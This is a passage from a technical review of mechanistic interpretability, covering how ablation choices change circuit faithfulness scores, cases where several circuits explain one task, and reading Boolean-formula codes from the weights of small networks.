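- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

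Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect-object circuit, changing one thing about the original test at a time. In that test, Wang and colleagues had replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average, at each token position, over sentences with three unrelated names. The table shows the results.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | much higher |
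| Use values from another sentence instead of averages | lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | lower |
| Compute the averages from more sentences | higher |
| Test only sentences that name the subject first | higher than for the other word order |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | much higher |

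Some combinations scored above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Others scored below 0%, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and token positions, so an edge test at those positions fits their claim best. The median score on that test was well over 100%.

The last row of the table depends on whether averages are taken before or after percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 200%, with an average of 137.5%. With the second method, a sentence on which the full model is nearly undecided can dominate the average. In the real data, a few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can also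 hide many sentences with scores far above or below 100%.

The replacement value can push the model toward a wrong answer. One published circuit recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. If researchers replace all of the model's activations with averages, the model is right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing among three options. If they instead use activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy falls to 0%, because those activations encode the other athlete's sport.

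The choice of replacement values has just as large an effect in recent work. The copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in the four larger Pythia models kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy when the excluded edges carried values from another prompt. When those edges carried zeros instead, accuracy fell to near chance in the three largest models.

They also compared two ways of keeping a circuit intact. The stricter test keeps only the edges that the search selected. A common, looser test keeps all the outgoing edges of any component with at least one edge in the circuit, including edges that the search rejected. They applied both tests to the edges that their searches had selected for every group of tokens. Depending on the model, accuracy was 0.51 to 0.99 with the looser test and 0.12 to 0.62 with the stricter one.

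Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task that a circuit explains. Zero ablation removes everything a head contributes, so the indirect-object circuit must include the parts that make the model output a name at all. Replacing the head's output with its average over similar sentences preserves whatever those sentences have in common, so the circuit only needs the parts that choose between names. Both circuits are legitimate explanations of different tasks.

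### Many circuits for one mechanism

A perfect score can still leave several candidates. The following network decides whether exactly one of two inputs is on. It has four hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₄ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The network answers yes if the total ½h₁ + ½h₂ + ½h₃ − h₄ is at least ½.

| x₁, x₂ | ½h₁ + ½h₂ | ½h₃ − h₄ | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
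| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1, 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | yes |
| 0, 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

If a researcher sets h₃ and h₄ to zero, h₁ and h₂ still give the right answer on every input by detecting when x₁ is on without x₂, or x₂ without x₁. The other pair, h₃ and h₄, also gives the right answer on every input without h₁ and h₂, by detecting when anything is on and then cancelling the case in which both are. Replacing the missing pair with its average, ¼, doesn't change any answers either. The researcher could report either pair as a faithful circuit and describe a different algorithm each time. More data can't distinguish between them because there are no other inputs.

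A completeness test exposes the problem because the full network still works without h₁ and h₂. Resampling also exposes it, because if the input is 0, 0 and the missing pair takes its value from the input 1, 0, the total is ½ and the answer is wrong.

Méloux and colleagues found in 2025 that small networks trained on Boolean functions often have more than one valid explanation. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the study listed every valid explanation. Single networks had several circuits with zero error, single circuits had several valid interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network's internal states. The number of explanations grew dramatically with network size.

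*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the study of copying circuits in Pythia models, tests whether this also happens in language models. Each of its prompts contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits shared on average 38.5% of their combined edges when they were found with words from the same frequency group, and 36.6% when the words came from different groups, so most of the variation came from the search itself. On new data from the same group, a circuit kept between 99% and 102% of its accuracy.

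To find out whether the differing edges did anything special for their own group, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges that the search had selected for every group. They then added the edges that it had selected for only one group and measured the gain in accuracy on each:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other groups / gain on the edges' own group

A value of 1 means that the added edges help all groups equally. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the edges' own group and by 0.733 on the others, which gives a value of 0.97. The lowest value in any model was 0.81. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement also found broad transfer.

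A negative result like this means little if the method can't detect different mechanisms when they exist. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and answer from a table it had memorised during training after another. Direct ablations confirmed that six of the models used attention heads for copying and MLP layers for the table. In these models, circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their edges and worked equally well on each other's data. Circuits for different rules shared 21%, and the extra edges from one gave no benefit on the other.

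However, the copying circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with common words reached 71.7% accuracy on rarer ones, while circuits found with rarer words reached 92.1% on common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, because the searches with rarer words kept more edges.

### One circuit for several mechanisms

The opposite error is also possible. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed prompts from two tasks and searched for a single circuit. They used a formula that subtracts the performance of an empty circuit, one in which the researcher has ablated everything:

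faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference between the correct answer and the answer to the corrupted prompt. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and a score of 0 means it does no better than the empty circuit.

Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5% of edges. One pair of tasks was addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model is given a list of objects in boxes and outputs what is in one of the boxes.

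| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| A 50/50 mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, so the two tasks evidently rely on different mechanisms. But the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. The model has roughly a million edges, so a circuit with 5% of them has about 50,000, which is plenty for two mechanisms. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding and 2% in neither. A researcher who didn't know about the mixture would have no reason to suspect it from the score.

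A single task may be a mixture of cases that use different circuits. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others, which gave 136 pairs across three models. In 43 pairs, both circuits worked on the other variant. In 86, only one did, and in 7, neither did. For example, a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

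The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms. The 86 one-way pairs are harder to interpret, because the circuit for one variant may contain the circuit for the other. In one test on Llama, a circuit for adding three numbers also covered sums of two, but a circuit for adding two didn't cover sums of three.

As with the copying circuits, the overlap between two circuits was a poor predictor of whether they transferred in both directions or only one. Among the variants, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one. Testing each circuit on the other's data was far more informative.

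Rai and colleagues suggest sorting the prompts before searching for circuits. Their method gives each prompt a vector that records which edges matter for it, groups similar vectors, and finds one circuit per group. In the seven clearest pairs, it separated the two variants well, with all the indirect-object prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts landing in groups dominated by a single variant. But only four of those pairs then produced circuits that clearly covered different variants. On the remaining 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. The method also assumes that the edge scores reflect the mechanism, which is part of what needs testing.

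### Models with a known mechanism

Researchers know a ground-truth model's mechanism in advance, so they can check whether a method finds it. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program directly into the weights of a small transformer. One of its standard test programs reads a string and computes, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are "x".

Even in the compiled model, which edges belong in the circuit depends on the ablation. One edge carries only the positions of the characters. Positions are the same in every string, so resampling, which replaces the edge's value with one from another string, has no effect, and the edge doesn't belong in the circuit. Setting the value to zero destroys the positions, so under zero ablation the edge does belong. Conmy and colleagues counted the edge as part of the true circuit but used resampling to search for the circuit, and none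 of their three search methods fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the circuit and to search for it, and had all three methods score individual edges, each method recovered the true circuit perfectly on both programs they tried.

InterpBench is a set of small, semi-synthetic transformers with known mechanisms. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten of its tasks and four published circuits from pretrained language models to test whether faithfulness identifies the better of two circuits of equal size. Their faithfulness score was the negative KL divergence between the full model's outputs and the circuit's. Their second measure, Q, was how often the circuit gave the model's answer on separate prompts or, for one task, how often it gave a correct answer. They always measured Q by resampling, and they counted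 a pair as misranked when the circuit with the lower Q had the higher faithfulness score.

They applied four search methods, including ACDC and EAP-IG, and compared circuits that came from the same method. Misranking was common:

| Replacement used for faithfulness | Pairs misranked, published tasks | Pairs misranked, InterpBench |
|---|---|---|
| Values from another prompt | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Averages | 27.6% | 12.0% |
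| Zeros | 41.2% | 28.9% |

The first row needs some caution because many of the misranked circuits were nearly equal. Among the EAP-IG circuits for the published tasks, the average loss in Q was 1.1 percentage points. Geng and colleagues measured Q on 100 prompts with three replacements each, so on a task with one answer per prompt, that is about three answers out of 300. The other rows partly repeat Miller and colleagues' finding, because they compare a score under one ablation with behaviour under another.

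Still, some errors were far too large to be noise. Geng and colleagues also made circuits by swapping edges in and out of the known mechanisms. On one InterpBench task, the altered circuit scored better than the true one in 71.7% of comparisons under zero ablation. In those comparisons, its answers matched the model's less often than the true circuit's did, by an average of 61 percentage points.

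Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. During the test, the heads in a circuit still run, but some of their inputs are replaced with values from other prompts, averages or zeros. A circuit can therefore score well because it is robust to these replacements, even if it is a worse account of what the model normally does. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the model's real signals on some of the edges outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, some choice of edges reversed the ranking, and the reversal held on new prompts. In 60, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded edges was enough. However, they tried up to 50 choices per pair, and a restored signal may carry information that the circuit couldn't have computed. The experiment shows that context can determine which circuit ranks higher, but it doesn't provide a better way to score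 circuits.

On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, the average EAP-IG circuit scored higher on Q than the known mechanism at the same size, and on the tenth it tied. A circuit that scores higher than the true one can't be identical to it. A high Q therefore doesn't establish mechanistic faithfulness, the stronger property that the parts in an explanation are the ones the model computes with. Geng and colleagues make the same reservation about their own measure.

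In 2025, Mueller and colleagues introduced MIB, a benchmark for comparing mechanistic interpretability methods on the same terms. It tests how well they find circuits and locate where a model stores a given variable. A variant of EAP-IG leads the circuit-finding methods on MIB, though Bayat Makou and colleagues report that other attribution-based methods remain competitive.

A method's rank on one set of tasks is a poor predictor of its rank on another. On the InterpBench tasks of Geng and colleagues, EAP-IG circuits matched the model's answers at least 99.7% of the time on average, and ACDC circuits between 96.6% and 99.4%, depending on the task. ACDC did better on the copying task of Bayat Makou and colleagues. In the four larger models, its circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept only 2% to 15%.

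### What better practice can repair

Several of these failures have fairly simple remedies. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit in the form its authors describe, with edge ablations if it consists of edges, and describing the procedure exactly. They also recommend reporting the circuit's worst-case performance as well as its average. Repeating the search and keeping only the edges that most runs select raised the accuracy of the copying circuits by about five percentage points. Repeated searches take a lot of compute, though. The original extraction took about 736 GPU-hours for models of at most 1.4 billion parameters. Testing each circuit on variants of its task can reveal a mixture that a single score would hide.

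Researchers can also test what they claim each part does. In causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, they replace a part's activation with its activation on another input that their explanation treats as equivalent. If they claim that a neuron detects even numbers, for example, they can replace its value on one even number with its value on any other, and the output shouldn't change. This is stricter than testing whether the part matters, but a full test follows every path through the model separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so a full test is often impractical.

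Other limits remain however careful the researcher is. Tests on a chosen dataset miss parts like the idle neuron B described earlier. To find them, the researcher has to change the inputs or argue from the weights, and in very small networks an argument from the weights can amount to a proof. There is also no neutral value to replace a removed part with. Zeros remove information that the rest of the model depends on, averages keep some of what the part contributed, and values from another prompt can introduce a wrong answer. And when a network computes the same thing in two ways, both mechanisms are real, so the researcher can't identify a single real one from the outputs alone.

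One reply is that a circuit doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Bayat Makou and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse part of the model that recovers much of its performance on a task, and they accept that the result depends on the method. Their copying circuits from repeated runs gave nearly the same accuracy on each other's data, so any of them could be used to predict how well the model copies such words. Removing any one of the 75 circuits cut the model's accuracy to 0.44% or less, so any of them could also be used to disable copying.

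How adequate the reply is depends on what the researcher wants to use the circuit for. In the four-neuron network above, a researcher who knew only about h₁ and h₂ could predict every answer correctly. But deleting them to disable the behaviour would change nothing. She would also be wrong to claim that the network works only by comparing one input with the other.

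## What can be read from the weights of a small network alone?

Every ablation test depends on which inputs the researcher runs and what replaces the removed parts. Reading the weights directly avoids both choices. Adler and colleagues do this for very small networks with a method they call combinatorial interpretability. They sort weights and biases into positive, negative and zero, and look for patterns in the signs. They train the networks on Boolean formulas, which combine true-or-false variables with AND, OR and NOT, so they can compare what they find in the weights with the formula that produced the training data.

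### Two inputs that share a code

The method grew out of a network designed by hand. One of its layers computes three ANDs: x₃ AND x₆, x₂ AND x₄, and x₇ AND x₉. For the first, x₃ and x₆ both have a weight of 1 into neurons 4 and 10 and a weight of 0 into every other neuron. Each neuron has a bias of −1, so neurons 4 and 10 both compute the AND as ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1).

The set {4, 10} is a feature channel code, the set of neurons onto which the network maps all the inputs needed for one feature. The weight matrix has a row for each neuron and a column for each input, so two inputs with the same code have identical columns.

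With many ANDs and few neurons, codes have to overlap. In this layer, x₂ AND x₄ shares neuron 2 with x₇ AND x₉. If only x₂ and x₇ are on, neuron 2 outputs 1 although neither AND is true. The next layer can reduce this false signal by averaging over the whole code. If one neuron fires by mistake, the average is 0.5 for a code of two neurons and 0.1 for a code of ten. Larger codes therefore tolerate some overlap, as long as no two share many neurons.

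### A trained network with the same kind of code

Adler and colleagues wanted to know whether gradient descent finds such codes without help. They trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output neuron on this formula:

(x₃ ∧ x₁₁) ∨ (x₉ ∧ x₁₃) ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₆) ∨ (x₀ ∧ x₄) ∨ (x₅ ∧ x₁₂) ∨ (x₇ ∧ x₁₅) ∨ (x₈ ∧ x₁₀) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₁₄)

Here ∧ means AND and ∨ means OR, so the answer is "true" if both variables are on in at least one of the eight pairs. The training set had 30,000 random inputs, each with two to six variables on.

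The trained weight matrix looks disordered at first. It becomes readable if we put the two columns of each pair side by side and separate the hidden neurons by the sign of their output weight. I­n what follows, a positive neuron is one with a positive output weight, which pushes the answer towards "true", and a negative neuron pushes it towards "false". In every positive neuron, the two weights of a pair are almost identical and the bias is negative, as in the hand-built layer. The positive weights give the codes, three of which are:

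| Pair | Neurons in its code |
|---|---|
| x₃ ∧ x₁₁ | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
| x₉ ∧ x₁₃ | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| x₅ ∧ x₁₂ | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |

The inputs x₃ and x₄ belong to different pairs, but both have positive weights into neurons 0 and 4. Turning both on therefore activates those two neurons and produces a false signal, though a weaker one than the signal from x₃ and x₁₁, which activate six neurons.

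Neurons with negative output weights cancel what remains. Neuron 3, for example, has positive weights on x₃ and x₄ but a negative weight on x₁₁. It fires for the false pair and pulls the answer towards "false". For the true pair, its two inputs largely cancel, so it has little effect.

As a simplified example, suppose every weight into the hidden neurons is 1 or −1, the positive neurons have a bias of −0.6 and an output weight of 1, and neuron 3 has a bias of 0 and an output weight of −2.

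| Inputs on | From positive neurons | From neuron 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃, x₁₁ | 6 × 1.4 = 8.4 | 0 | 8.4 |
| x₃, x₄ | 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 | 2 × (−2) = −4 | −1.2 |

This also explains why training tends to give the two members of a pair opposite signs in negative neurons. The members of a true pair then cancel each other out in those neurons, while mismatched inputs often don't.

The codes overlap even though each AND could have had its own neuron. Adler and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that this happens because far more solutions have overlapping codes than separate ones, which makes gradient descent more likely to find one with overlap.

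### Recovering the formula

Sorting the columns by pair requires knowing the pairs, and Adler and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds them from the first layer's weights. The algorithm replaces every weight with its absolute value, then matches each column with the column it correlates with most strongly.

Taking absolute values matters because a pair's weights agree in sign in positive neurons but tend to disagree in negative ones. Suppose a network has two neurons of each kind:

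| Input | Positive neuron 1 | Positive neuron 2 | Negative neuron 1 | Negative neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| x₁₁ | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The correlation between these two rows of numbers is exactly 0. Without the signs, both rows become 2, 1, 2, 1, and the correlation is 1.

Adler and colleagues tested the algorithm on networks of several sizes, with training sets of several sizes and ten random formulas for each combination. It almost always recovered the whole formula once the network had enough training data to make few errors on new inputs. With too little data, the network and the algorithm both did worse.

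This is strong evidence that the trained weights contain the formula, and finding it required no activations. But the algorithm works only because the researchers already knew that the formula consisted of two-variable ANDs. Given any other network, it would still return a best match for every column. The researchers also scored the algorithm's output against the formula that generated the data, so the test doesn't show what a poorly trained network computes instead. Although the method is about signs, its most successful algorithm uses only magnitudes.

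In another experiment, researchers trained a network on an AND of eight ORs, whose first two clauses were (x₃ ∨ x₁₁) and (x₉ ∨ x₁₂), and expected hidden neurons to compute the ORs. The weights showed instead that most hidden neurons were negative and detected pairs in which both variables were off, using a soft version of ReLU(1 − x₃ − x₁₁). The network output "false" if both variables in any pair were off. The two descriptions are logically equivalent, so comparing inputs and outputs could not have distinguished them, but only the second matches how the network computes its answer.

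### How many ANDs fit into a layer

Adler and colleagues next increased the number of ANDs until training failed. The networks had 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons. Each formula was an OR of 2 to 64 clauses, and each clause was an AND of four variables. They tried ten random formulas in each setting, with 20,000 training examples per formula. To build a "false" example, they turned on only three of a clause's four variables and added others from elsewhere, so the network could not succeed by counting how many variables were on.

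For all three sizes, errors began to accumulate when the number of clauses reached roughly the number of hidden neurons. To explain this, the researchers counted how often all four variables of a clause had positive weights into the same positive neuron, a pattern they call 4P. With 64 neurons and four clauses, each clause had about 14 such patterns. Random signs would have produced about two, because roughly 32 neurons are positive and four random signs are all positive one time in 16.

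Their explanation for the errors is that the layer runs out of room for these patterns. For j hidden neurons, ℓ inputs and k clauses, the estimate goes as follows:

1. About half the neurons are positive, which gives j/2.
2. About half of each positive neuron's ℓ weights are positive. If all of them were, the neuron couldn't distinguish four variables from one clause from four variables from different clauses.
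3. The positive neurons therefore have about jℓ/4 positive weights. Each pattern uses four of them, so there is room for jℓ/16 patterns.
4. Divided among k clauses, that leaves jℓ/(16k) patterns per clause.

With 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 clauses, the estimate is 2, and the trained networks had almost exactly 2. Errors began when the average fell below a threshold between 1.5 and 2. Adler and colleagues found no sign that the networks had an alternative solution.

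The match is impressive, but the experiment used only one number of inputs, ℓ = 32. There, the estimate equals 2 exactly when k = j, which is where the errors begin. With 64 inputs, the estimate would equal 2 when there are twice as many clauses as neurons, but the experiment doesn't test whether the errors would begin there.

The estimate is also not a strict limit, because it assumes that different clauses don't share positive weights. For 32 neurons and 128 clauses, it gives 0.5 patterns per clause, while coin flips would give 1. Adler and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and report that networks trained on shorter clauses, which overlap more, can handle many more clauses.

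Training curves show that 4P patterns are only part of the solution. In networks with 32 neurons and four clauses, these patterns stopped becoming more common by the second epoch (pass through the data). The error was still around 55% when the positive neurons had settled. It disappeared only after another pattern, 3N1P, had become common in the negative neurons.

A 3N1P neuron has one positive and three negative weights for a clause, for example 2, −1, −1 and −1, with a bias of 1. If all four variables are on, the total is 2 − 3 + 1 = 0 and the neuron doesn't fire. If one of the variables with a negative weight is off, the total is 1, so the neuron fires and lowers the output. If only the variable with the positive weight is off, the total is −2, so the neuron can't detect it. To detect every case where exactly one variable is off, the network needs several such neurons with the positive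 weight on different variables.

### What theory allows

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, designed the original codes to work out in theory how many features a layer can compute if it has fewer neurons than features. They assume that only a few inputs are on at a time.

Adler and Shavit derive their lower bound by counting. Suppose one architecture must be able to rearrange 1,000 inputs into any order, with its parameters alone determining which order. There are 1,000!, or about 2⁸⁵³⁰, possible orders, so the parameters must contain at least 8,530 bits. If each weight stores one bit, a square weight matrix needs at least 93 neurons on each side, because 92² is 8,464. Adler and Shavit extend the argument to networks that sometimes make mistakes.

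By the same reasoning, computing m′ two-variable ANDs takes at least √(m′ log m′) neurons, up to constant factors. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that does it without errors using about √m′ · log m′ neurons, so the bound is nearly tight. It implies that n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. The number of features a layer can represent is much larger and may grow exponentially with n.

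Adler and Shavit's construction uses three techniques, depending on how many ANDs each input feeds into. It uses shared codes for inputs that feed into only a few, which they consider the most realistic case.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that has to compute the AND of every pair of m inputs. Each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it fires if at least two inputs in its subset are on. To find out whether x₁ and x₂ are both on, we average the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both. If only x₁ and x₂ are on, each of these neurons outputs 1, so the average is 1. If only x₁ and x₉ are on, only the neurons in this group that also read x₉ fire. If those are one in twenty, the average is 0.05.

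The number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log m if the inputs are not in superposition, and roughly as m^(2/3) if they are. Both are far below the number of pairs, m(m − 1)/2. Hänni and colleagues also prove that the same ANDs can be read off a wide enough layer with random weights, using positive and negative readout weights. Being able to read an AND from a layer's activations therefore does not prove that the layer learned to compute it. For the same reason, the 4P counts mean little without the coin-flip comparison.

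Trained networks don't always find the solutions that theorists construct. For the all-pairs problem, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* describes a trained network in which every neuron helps to compute every output. Listing the neurons in each code would be useless there, because every list would be the same. *Compressed Computation* (2025) also studies dense circuits for this problem, but its network is limited only in neurons and has plenty of parameters, so it is far from the theoretical limits.

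The scaling experiments are far from those limits too. In theory, a layer can compute many more features than it has neurons, but the networks trained on four-variable clauses began to fail when they had about as many features to compute as neurons. Adler and colleagues say that these networks don't really achieve superposition. The comparison with theory is loose because the theoretical results concern two-variable ANDs with separate outputs, while the trained networks had to output only whether any clause was true. Still, the experiments are better evidence that codes form than that codes let a network compute more features than it has neurons.

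### Reading past an embedding

So far, each column of the weight matrix has belonged to one known variable. In a deeper network, the inputs to a layer are themselves mixtures of features. Adler and colleagues propose to treat each layer's weight matrix as a product:

Wᵢ ≈ Cᵢ Dᵢ

The decoding matrix Dᵢ turns the previous layer's activations back into separate features, and the coding matrix Cᵢ maps these features onto the codes for the next computation. The network stores only the product of these two matrices.

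A two-variable example shows why the product can be hard to read. Suppose an embedding replaces x₁ and x₂ with their sum and their difference:

C₀ = [1 1; 1 −1]

A neuron with weights (1, 0) uses only the first of its two inputs, but that input is x₁ + x₂, so its weights on the original variables are (1, 1), the pattern for an AND. A neuron with weights (0, 1) uses only x₁ − x₂, so its weights on the original variables are (1, −1), the opposite-sign pattern of the negative neurons. Multiplying W₁ by C₀ gives the weights on the original variables for every neuron at once.

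Adler and colleagues did this for networks with two kinds of embedding, one random and the other a Hadamard matrix similar to the one in the example above but larger. In both cases W₁ looked random, but W₁C₀ showed the familiar codes. Large weights in W₁ were also misleading. One neuron's two largest weights did not indicate which ANDs it helped to compute.

The method worked because the researchers knew C₀ and nothing nonlinear lay between it and W₁. After the first hidden layer, every activation has passed through a ReLU, so the next decoding matrix can't be found by simply inverting a known matrix. The product alone also doesn't determine its factors, just as 12 could be 3 × 4 or 2 × 6. Adler and colleagues leave the general method as an open problem and suggest learning the decoding matrix with a sparse autoencoder. That would work on one layer at a time but require running the network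 to collect activations.

Their closest approach to a deeper network is a single hidden layer of 32 neurons with several outputs, each with its own formula of eight four-variable clauses. With two outputs, both answers were right on 97.3% of test inputs, and nearly every positive neuron contributed mainly to one output. With three outputs, all answers were right on 95.05%, but the codes were less clean. With four, there were as many clauses as neurons, and error rates rose to about a third. None of these networks has a second hidden layer, so they don't test whether the decoding can continue from one layer to the next.

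### How codes begin

Researchers can also use the translated weights W₁C₀ to study how codes form. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) uses them to study Frankle and Carbin's 2019 lottery ticket hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a large network contains a small subnetwork that can do nearly as well when trained on its own from the same initial weights. Researchers usually find such a subnetwork by training the full network, deleting the less important weights, resetting the rest to their initial values and training again.

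Deleting a weight behind an embedding can make a neuron respond to more variables. In the two-variable example, a neuron with weights (1, 1) has translated weights (2, 0), so it responds only to x₁. If we delete its second weight, its weights become (1, 0) and its translated weights become (1, 1), which is an AND code.

Bebchuk and Shavit observed something similar in a real run. They kept a quarter of the first layer's weights, chosen by their size after training, deleted the rest, and reset the kept weights to their initial values. Even before retraining, the layer had many more codes than before the deletion, and the network's accuracy was 0.856. Retraining raised the accuracy to 0.963, close to the full network's 0.978.

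To find out whether the choice of weights matters, they compared first layers with the same number of nonzero weights, averaging over five runs with each of three embeddings:

| First layer | Nonzero weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 neurons, all weights | 256 | 0.707 |
| 32 neurons, random half of the weights | 256 | 0.736 |
| 32 neurons, half selected after training, then reset | 256 | 0.767 |
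| 32 neurons, all weights | 512 | 0.771 |

Spreading the same number of weights over more neurons helped even when the weights were selected at random. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) had reported the same effect and attributed it to reduced interference between features. Selecting the weights after training closed nearly all of the remaining gap.

The selected weights started closer to suitable codes than the random weights did, specifically in the places where codes later formed. At initialization, about 37% of all combinations of neuron and clause were within one wrong sign of a suitable code, for both the selected and the random weights. Among the combinations that later became codes, the share was 69% for the selected weights and 55% for the random ones. Starting close didn't guarantee that a code would form, because training often discarded promising codes in neurons that were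 already crowded and sometimes rebuilt a code in a different neuron.

On this account, a lottery ticket is a set of places where codes are about to form. The account is more specific than most explanations of lottery tickets, but some of its evidence is indirect. A code that starts one sign away from completion is likely to be completed under any selection, so the relevant figure is the 14-percentage-point difference, not the 69%. With 128 to 256 hidden neurons, several rules for selecting weights gave near-maximum accuracy, so the choice of weights mattered much less. Bebchuk and Shavit limit their claim to small networks that compute Boolean formulas.

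*The Feature-Space Alignment Hypothesis for Neural Network Sparsity* comes closer to a causal test. When ordinary pruning removed so many weights that accuracy collapsed, the translated weights also diverged from those of the full network. The researchers then chose sparse weights to preserve the translated ones. With the same amount of retraining, these networks recovered performance at sparsity levels where ordinary pruning failed, on both vision and logic tasks.

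### Finding groups without knowing what they do

Another way to look for structure in weights needs no formula. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan and colleagues (2021) treat a network as a graph in which each neuron is a node and the absolute value of each weight is the strength of a connection. They then split the graph into groups with strong connections inside and weak connections between them. For each group, they divide the total strength of the connections that leave it by the total strength of all its neurons' connections. A lower sum of these fractions means a better split.

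"Clusterability in Neural Networks" found that trained networks usually divide into groups of neurons more cleanly than randomly initialized ones, and often more cleanly than networks with the same weights in shuffled positions. The second comparison matters because training changes the distribution of weights, which could by itself affect how cleanly a network divides.

This method can be applied to networks whose tasks have nothing to do with logic, but a researcher would need another method to find out what each group of strongly connected neurons computes. Because the graph uses absolute values, a neuron that adds x₃ and x₁₁ looks the same as one that subtracts them, though the first supports the AND and the second cancels false alarms. The groups also can't overlap, so the method has to assign neuron 6 in the 16-neuron network above to a single group, even though it belongs to all three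 codes in the table. Clustering could still show which parts of a large network are worth examining.

### What signs leave out

Signs alone often don't determine what a neuron computes. Each neuron in this table has two positive weights of 1 and a negative bias:

| Bias | Output with one input on | Output with both on | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | close to OR |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | AND |
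| −2 | 0 | 0 | never fires |

Adler and colleagues use magnitudes to distinguish ANDs from ORs. In ten networks trained on ANDs, the average bias of the positive neurons was −0.61. In ten trained on a simple OR, it was 0.008, and every bias was within about 0.03 of zero. Differences in weight size also reduce interference. In one network with two clauses, the codes shared two neurons, but one clause had much smaller weights there and was computed mostly by neurons that the other clause didn't use.

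In one pattern-recognition task, a network with 128 inputs and 128 hidden neurons must detect four consecutive ones. The codes for neighbouring positions are clearly visible in the weights, with an average of about 13 neurons per position. Adler and colleagues wrote a program that detects the pattern from these codes and the activations of the positive neurons, using a threshold they set by hand.

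| | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.71% | 1.65% |
| Program based on the codes | 6.82% | 7.66% |

The program also identified the exact positions of all the runs in 83% of cases, though the network had only learned to detect whether there was one. The codes clearly explain much of the network's behavior, but the program makes several times as many errors as the network, so it is an incomplete account of how the network reaches its answers. Adler and colleagues describe their results for several small networks as complete mechanistic interpretations, as does *Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability*, the conference version. That description fits the recovered two-variable formulas better than it fits this task. The task is also closer to logic than it seems, since "four consecutive ones" is itself an OR of four-variable ANDs.

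A larger obstacle to using the weights alone is that the researchers already knew which variables to group. With 32 inputs, there are 35,960 possible sets of four. If coin flips set the signs in a network with 16 positive neurons, about a quarter of these sets would have two or more 4P patterns. A network of this size that has learned 32 clauses has an average of two patterns per clause, so counting patterns could not separate the 32 real clauses from the roughly 9,500 sets that match by chance. When a network has learned only a few clauses, their codes are large enough to stand out.

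The problem is harder in language models, because nobody has a list of their features and some of their strong connections are only interference. Bebchuk and Shavit suggest that larger networks may need approximate lists of features from sparse autoencoders. A researcher who used such a list would still read the codes from the weights, but would describe them in terms of features learned from activations.

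## Can an explanation of a small network be proved from its weights?

Adler and colleagues could check what they read from the weights against the formula behind the training data. A proof would go further by deriving from the weights a guarantee covering all possible inputs, for example that the network answers at least 95% of them correctly.

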